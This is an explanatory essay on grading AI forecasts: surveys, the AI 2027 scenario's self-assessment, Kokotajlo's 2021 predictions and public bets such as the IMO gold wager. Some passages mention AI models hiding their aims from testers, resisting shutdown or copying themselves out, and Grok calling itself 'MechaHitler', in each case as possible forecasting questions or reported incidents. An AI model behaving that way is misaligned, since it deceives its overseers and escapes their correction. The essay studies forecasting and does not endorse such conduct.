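A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, covered a single year and a group much more worried about AI. Its 421 forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

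| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | Somewhat high |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
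| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Revenue surprised forecasters the most. Many who explained their answers had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell within only 58% of these ranges for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

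The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

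A group of forecasters who were unusually worried about AI predicted most benchmark results reasonably well a year ahead. There was no similar group of less worried forecasters to compare them with. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three named members of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard. These are good results, but staff could choose whether to be named, and any who did badly had a reason not to be. The project's Eli Lifland stayed anonymous because he was deciding how the questions resolved.

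The 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the amount AI speeds up people's work. Its final scores cannot be calculated until the year ends.

### The continuing expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel that surveys 339 experts roughly every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Early results suggest that forecasters are still underestimating AI's abilities. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

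The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best system would reach 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated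 it* (2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander writes that, that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at only 5%.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He chose the examples himself, but he includes his own failures, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

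In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Events may be changing people's minds about AI after argument failed to. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. These ratings measure importance, not danger, and experts still consider a catastrophe caused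 by AI unlikely. They put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The institute now also publishes forecasts by a group of AI models of catastrophic risks. Alexander reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have underestimated AI progress too. Doing well on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

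Some of the panel's questions resolve by the panel's own future opinion, which once led to a serious reporting error. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each of three scenarios for 2030 as the best match for events. It then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. But a hypothetical forecaster who expected 23% of her colleagues to call progress rapid would answer 23% even if she was sure that progress would be moderate. A critic pointed out the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), and the institute corrected its report.

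### Why so few questions are about misalignment

Very few of these questions are about AI systems misbehaving. Open Philanthropy's 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing power, research papers and economic indicators. Of AI Digest's 11 questions for 2025, five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public opinion. None of the 122 was mainly about law. Only one, about OpenAI's rating for model autonomy, came close to misalignment, and that rating measured whether a model could do things such as avoid being shut down, not whether it tended to do them.

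The organisers picked these questions for particular purposes, so they are not a random sample. On open platforms, where users can ask about anything, the share is probably higher, and questions about law are easy to find. A reasonable guess is that misaligned behaviour accounts for a few per cent of AI questions at most, and capabilities for the largest share. A better estimate would require classifying a random sample of questions from each platform.

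Benchmarks, revenue and laws are popular subjects for forecasting questions partly because somebody else publishes the answer. The judge only has to look up a company's announced score or check whether a parliament passed a bill. There are few regularly published figures on AI misbehaviour. Forecasters could predict how often agents will exceed the intended scope in the UK AI Security Institute's next round of tests, but the answer would depend on which models and tasks the institute chose, whether it left the safeguards on, and whether it published another report.

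Another difficulty is choosing how severe an event to ask about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback about existential risk comes slowly and that it is hard to find good *proxy questions*, which can resolve soon and stand in for questions that cannot. Worried and calm forecasters may both expect more minor incidents, and a catastrophe would show which of them was right too late to be useful. Questions about events of intermediate severity are more helpful, such as whether a model will keep copying itself to outside computers after its developer has tried to stop it. Forecasters may still give such events very low probabilities, in which case they learn almost nothing when the events don't happen.

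Deception makes some questions impossible to judge fairly. For example, a question might ask whether, by the end of 2027, testers will find a leading model hiding its aims from its developers. The answer would be no if no model hid its aims, but also if a model hid them well enough to fool every tester. In the second case, the forecasters who most feared deception would lose points even though they were right that it was happening.

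## Dated scenarios and prediction lists graded afterwards

A scenario is a dated story in which each event helps to cause the next, unlike a forecasting question, which covers one event. The best-known scenario in AI safety is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 the agents take over programming and then AI research, and within about a year AI far surpasses human experts. China steals the leading model, and both countries neglect safety as they race each other. The story has two endings, one in which humans lose control of AI and another in which the developers slow down in time.

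Readers can check the story's causal claims as well as its dates. If AI surpassed human experts in 2027 without first speeding up AI research, the date would be right but the theory behind it would be wrong. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that writing out every step can also show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that its plot has holes nobody can fix.

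The drawback, as he acknowledged, is that a full story is bound to be wrong somewhere. Ten independent claims with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all coming true. The claims in a scenario aren't independent, because many depend on how quickly AI improves. Most claims in AI 2027 also have no probability attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or likelihood ratio for them.

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo, the lead author, still thought 2027 the most likely year for AI to start improving itself explosively, but his median had slipped to 2028. If an event that the scenario places in mid-2027 happens in mid-2028, 27 months of predicted progress will have taken 39 months, which is about 70% of the predicted pace. Progress somewhat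 slower than the scenario would therefore match Kokotajlo's forecast.

### Turning the story into a measure of pace

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the scenario, it estimated a pace of progress, which is 1 if the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. It estimated the overall pace at about 0.65.

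| Measure | Prediction | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | Between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
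| How much AI speeds up AI software research ("uplift") | A steady rise | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain on SWE-bench, where the AI Digest forecasters had also expected too much. The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph the authors originally shared contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the original graph. Correcting an error is reasonable, though a reader who holds the authors to what they published would use 0.66.

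The overall figure also depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors considered less informative than what AI could do, so they averaged within categories first. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, whereas all 15 predictions together have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the authors chose the less flattering approach and explained why, but they had not fixed the weights in advance.

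The choice matters because the authors use the pace to revise their forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same calculation, the period would start around May 2027 at 84% and around April 2028 at 58%.

AI 2027's self-assessment rated most of the scenario's predictions without numbers as on pace, including the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. The scenario gave its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months, but the leading American companies were actually at most about two months apart. The self-assessment also acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario was published.

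Other predictions covered only the next few months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because they had come true about a month late. But the scenario appeared in April, so a prediction for August that came true in September took five months instead of four, or about 80% of the predicted pace.

### Disputes over the grades

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average gave too little weight to uplift, since the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The team had given themselves only 17% on that measure. Kokotajlo replied that the low grade came mostly from a change in the starting point. The team wrote the scenario before METR's trial with programmers came out, and they later decided they had overestimated uplift in early 2025.

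As an invented example, suppose the authors thought AI was multiplying the speed of research by 1.20 and predicted 1.40 by the end of the year. They now believe it rose from 1.03 to 1.23. The increase is 15% of what they predicted if measured from 1.20, but all of it if measured from the corrected starting point of 1.03. The low grade correctly shows that AI was less useful than the scenario predicted, but it doesn't show that AI was improving at only 15% of the predicted speed. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade was an educated guess.

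Second Thoughts had also written that company revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Lifland explained that this figure averaged revenue and company value, so with value at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. The blogger corrected the post. Lifland considered company values about on trend by then, since the scenario had a leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's value was $852 billion, and Lifland replied that he trusted private share markets, where the price was higher.

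Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project post also questioned its verbal grades. The project had counted AI's ability to help with bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk ratings. One reader replied that these were precautions, and that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stricter protection. The Active Site trial gives this objection some support, since beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to finish the core laboratory tasks. Another reader asked how predictions about OpenBrain's model Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no real model yet had the time horizon that the project's graph seemed to give Agent-1.

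### How the grade changed during 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the current speed of progress to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed by a wide margin. Dropping them makes sense for estimating current speed, but the new figure isn't comparable with the earlier 65%, and a failed prediction no longer lowers the grade.

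The forecasters' largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, and they wondered whether they should have used a better measure than the survey they chose. They may be right, since surveys can miss a real change. But anyone who reconsiders only the measures that went badly will get a better grade over time. Dating the predictions doesn't remove this freedom to reconsider measures after seeing the results, which preregistration is meant to remove from experiments.

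The authors accepted that the story was clearly wrong in predicting that China's government would merge the country's AI projects. They were more flexible about the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind. The version of the August post on their blog puts the gap at about seven months and calls the prediction "basically right". Another version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it at about four months, with the same verdict. Both gaps are fairly close to six months, but nobody had said beforehand how large an error would count as wrong.

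Outsiders have to make similar choices. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone unconnected to the project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 that were still "emerging" or "not yet testable" raises the share to 27 out of 31, or 87%.

The uplift measure reversed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the story. METR's estimate covers one company and is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

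Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' forecasting model had given this much acceleration less than a 4% chance, which is at least 4.6 bits of surprise on the logarithmic score. On this point the 2025 story did better than its authors' later model. They now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. People who keep revising their forecasts build up several records and could easily claim credit for whichever turns out best.

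### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He expected companies to build chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, then groups of agents that check one another's work. All of this happened roughly when he expected. He also predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

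He was wrong about several other things. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would help split the internet into separate ideological camps, and a chip shortage that would ease in 2024 as new factories opened. He thought agents would learn partly by playing games such as Diplomacy, but companies mostly trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China but expected them in 2024, and they came in 2022.

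Kokotajlo and his collaborators made several of the best-known assessments. Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, said of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is more systematic. It picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are eight and six, an addition error.) The share of correct predictions fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as one would expect for predictions made further ahead.

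The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. He also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 to make up for the missing probabilities, but he did so in 2025, when he already knew the outcomes.

Graders can also disagree about the same claim. The 2021 essay predicted that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it among the failures because companies did train some bigger models. When discussing propaganda with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this". But he also thought its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, in which case no evidence could count against the prediction.

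The essay's success is some evidence for AI 2027, since the same person used much the same method for both. When Collier asked how much it should count, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers a shorter period but involves more technological changes, each of which could go differently.

### Sceptics' predictions for 2027

The AI 2027 team invited critics to write alternatives and planned to offer prizes for the best. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) responded with about 20 predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt believes that language models are good at "shallow thinking", meaning recall and step-by-step logic, but that their design makes them bad at the unconscious connections behind original ideas. Lunt therefore expects them to stop improving much well before superintelligence. The predictions are a useful record because this theory has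 implications that contradict AI 2027.

With a year to go, several of Lunt's predictions look doubtful. The prediction that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Lunt also expected broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, but Todd found in October 2026 that nearly everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Finally, Lunt predicted that AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, although a defender could argue that mathematics isn't science.

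Lunt's more important predictions still hold. AI has not fully automated AI research or reached superintelligence, and people still use the word "superintelligence" for something in the future. Other predictions will be hard to grade. Lunt predicted that "nothing particularly scary happens", and people already disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was scary. He also predicted that he would still believe AI improves his productivity by less than 25%, which only he can judge.

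After METR's report, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) made a narrower prediction in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every field. He suggests that progress outside AI research may depend on collecting new data, which takes time. Lifland and colleagues give AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the end of 2027 should provide some evidence about who is right. For example, if Tadepalli had given it a 10% chance and Lifland and colleagues 50%, its arrival by then would favour Lifland and colleagues by 5 to 1, while its absence would favour Tadepalli by only 1.8 to 1.

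Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true, and sets out what would have to happen beforehand for it to be on course. Both sides can use these milestones to check progress before the deadline.

A prediction list can also include probabilities. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, named five tasks she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of 2026 and five harder ones she thought it probably couldn't. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first five and one of the second five. She also gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at 50% success. Because she had written down a number, she could tell within about two months that it was too low, and she had said so by March in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

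### A standing rule for self-grading

Each edition of the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, each with an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later the same team grades them and publishes a reason for every verdict. The team promises never to edit the original wording or quietly revise a grade.

Since 2018 the team has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial successes and three misses, for a rate of 20%, or 45% with half credit. How generously partial successes are counted now matters more than it used to, because only eight of the previous 59 predictions were graded as partial.

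The rule counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did, so the team recorded a miss, even though spending later reached that level. Under AI 2027's method, the same prediction would have been right but slow. Measuring pace helps revise a forecast, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because almost any movement in the predicted direction earns partial credit.

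A hit rate alone doesn't show how skilled the forecasters are. The team argues that most of its predictions were unlikely to come true, so a 48% hit rate is better than it sounds. The team may well be right, but the predictions have no probabilities attached, so readers have to judge how unlikely each one was.

Scenario writers could borrow the best parts of this system by attaching a list of the claims they want graded, with a probability, weight and deadline for each, and naming an outside judge. They could still write the story itself freely.

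### Grading claims about alignment

The predictions that people have managed to grade are mostly about AI capabilities or companies' money and computing power. AI 2027 also makes claims about whether models are misaligned. In its section on late 2025, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain cannot tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest where they can check. Graders could check the claim that researchers would be uncertain, but not which explanation was true.

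They came closest to a checkable claim about misbehaviour when they predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They describe this as a potential counterexample but did not reach a verdict, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's behaviour was partly provoked. If it does count, they underestimated how badly models would behave, despite their worries about misalignment.

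The 2021 essay has a similar limitation. Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which AI systems could gain from treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier notes that this happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo predicted the argument correctly, but his success isn't evidence for either side of it.

The AI 2027 Tracker argues that risks are arriving before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before OpenBrain's Agent-2 was due to have comparable skill. This ability is dangerous and a good reason to improve security, but a perfectly obedient model could also have it.

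Even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 came true, the story's most alarming claims would remain untested. The blog Second Thoughts originally said that people who expect an AI explosion and people who expect slower, messier change "do not diverge in their predictions" until AI is about as capable as humans at almost everything. If so, grading predictions about earlier events cannot show which view is right. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though people would need to interpret it carefully and run experiments to get more. The blogger agreed that the wording was too strong and changed it to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

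## Public bets about AI

Before two people can bet, they have to find an event on which their predictions differ and agree on how to decide whether it has happened. A scenario writer can set the terms alone, but a bettor has an opponent who could lose and so has a reason to look for loopholes before agreeing to them. Bettors also risk losing money or reputation, which should discourage them from claiming more confidence than they have.

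The odds two people accept in a bet limit what each could believe about the outcome. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 gains on average only if her chance of winning is above 75% (300 / 400), and her opponent gains only if it is below 75%. If both accept, an observer can infer that her estimate is above 75% and his is below it. Fixed odds rule out some bets. Long Bets, a website for public wagers, allows only even odds. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* gives the example of one person who is certain of an event and another who thinks it 60% likely. At even odds, both would want to bet that it will happen, so they could not bet against each other.

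People can also win a bet without being right about the wider dispute. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of resources, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep making resources cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich accepted Simon's bet on whether five metals would cost more by 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But metal prices swing widely for reasons that have little to do with either theory. When economists later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900, Ehrlich's side won more than half of them.

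### The olympiad bet

The best-known bet in AI safety came out of a dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy in visible steps before it becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thinks it could go from modest economic importance to overwhelming power with little warning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an event to bet on where their views differed. Yudkowsky named several things that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including an economy that doubles in four years and a single model that costs $10 trillion to train. Christiano replied that he didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after humanity had faced the risk of misalignment. He was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but he saw almost no way for Yudkowsky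 to win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, for their bet. In February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold medal standard, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. They staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

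Gold would favour Yudkowsky with a likelihood ratio of 2 (16% to 8%), or one bit of evidence. No gold would favour Christiano with a ratio of about 1.1 (92% to 84%), or 0.13 bits. Both men thought no gold was much more likely, so they should have expected to learn very little. On average, a bet like this would move an observer 0.05 bits towards Yudkowsky if his 16% was exactly right, or 0.04 bits towards Christiano if his 8% was. At that rate, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take between 130 and 160 similar bets. Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets, and urged Yudkowsky to raise his figure beforehand if he wanted more credit for being right. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

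Christiano also wrote that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He would also conclude that he had been too sure of his picture of the future, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he was treating gold as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. To be consistent, he should have lowered the 25% to about 24% if no AI won gold. Yudkowsky replied about how they had arrived at the question, but did not say how either result would change his views.

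In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Prediction markets had considered gold unlikely that year. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given it a 2.3% chance, well below the 8% given by Christiano, who lost his bet.

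Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem, partly because he had written his rule carefully. Google's AlphaProof system had solved problem 6 in 2024, although, as a trader on Manifold pointed out, it took days. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted instead if it was about combinatorics (counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

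### How the markets on the olympiad resolved

The Manifold market on the bet left the decision to the two men and resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result. Months before the contest, traders had argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if its developers could show that it had never seen them. Christiano told them he would consider only how systems built before the 2025 contest did on its problems. A copy of the market that offered cash prizes, however, resolved as N/A.

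The real-money market in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which had 929 traders, also covered whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, but its listed sources were two particular prize competitions. Shares in "yes" have traded at a tenth of a cent. Before the contest, a commenter under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%, and another suspected that the real-money markets required an open-source model. In 2021 Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and worded his own forecast to exclude it. A trader who shared his view of AI could therefore have lost money betting on "yes", even though Yudkowsky's forecast was right.

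### What the medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' results revealed little about new abilities because the problems varied so much in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50, a rating he has given to only two other problems set since 2000. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not show whether the new models had surpassed either of those earlier results. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each model had only one submission and its five proofs had no logical gaps.

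Christiano had described this way of losing in advance. He wrote that an AI would get four attempts, so at least one year's problems would probably be fairly easy, and that this possibility accounted for most of his estimated probability of gold. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought this estimate was still too low, noting that in 2015 a program with specialised methods for geometry and equations might have scored 35 points without being able to attempt the hardest problem.

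Others thought the important news was the kind of system that won gold. Google and OpenAI used general-purpose language models, while AlphaProof was a specialised prover. But a specialised prover's gold would have counted equally under the bet, so Yudkowsky gets no extra credit for the kind of system that won. The mathematician Terence Tao added that a contestant of bronze standard might reach gold if given several days per problem or if a team leader could submit the best of several answers. He declined to comment on any company's result unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest.

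The bet is also weak evidence about whether progress is gradual or sudden. Christiano had warned that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Someone who expects gradual progress could cite the rise in Google's score from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, while someone who expects surprises could cite the forecasts. Christiano first suggested that an observer who trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won. A reader thought 5% more would be reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed, since the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's.

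### An offer to people who expected AI soon

In April 2022 two researchers offered a bet to anybody who would take it. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, had given more than a 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this much too high, and listed seven milestones:

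- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, the set of exam questions
- a training run with 10³⁰ operations, or one that would cost $1 billion in rented computing
- more than 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the IMO
- a robot that can unload a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything
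- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 date, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 date.

Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. At those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so it was reasonable to bet on an outcome he considered unlikely. Readers who took the offer as a prediction that AI would progress slowly misread the odds.

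Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. In a comment under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. When he finally looked through the MATH problems, he judged that about 80% of them needed no real mathematical insight. The previous record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what newer models could do. He had also set a milestone for training costs that would be met if the existing trend continued. He still thought he and Besiroglu had been right about the robot.

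This makes the loss hard to interpret. Over two years, Barnett moved his median date for AI to radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. But he attributed much of his mistake to the tests, and still expected a long gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects. A bet on the economy would have tested that belief more directly but taken much longer to settle.

The people who declined also had reasonable grounds. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance did not have to think it more than 50% likely that two of the seven milestones would be met by 2026, or more than 75% likely by 2030. Several critics doubted that a dangerous AI would need to drive a car or handle dishes. The 2030 bet was also a poor investment, since even someone certain to win would have tied up $3 for nearly eight years to gain $1, a return of about 3.8% a year. Barnett was later surprised that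 so few people had accepted, and one reader wondered whether people believed in short timelines as firmly as they said, but the terms alone could explain much of their reluctance.

Besiroglu has since bet on faster progress. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists Besiroglu's wager with the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. The odds are three to one in Besiroglu's favour, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Two other people have bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. "Interesting" is vague, but they have agreed that Litt will be the judge.

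A small bet can test a sceptic's theory well if the theory rules out the predicted outcome. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn to follow complex instructions within three years. The best one at the time could not draw "a red sphere on a blue cube" with a yellow pyramid beside it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such failures, and commenters disagreed. He claimed victory too early in September 2022 but later won. The result counts strongly against the view that these systems could never combine objects correctly, but only slightly against a forecast that it would take four years.

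### Marcus against Brundage and Musk

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

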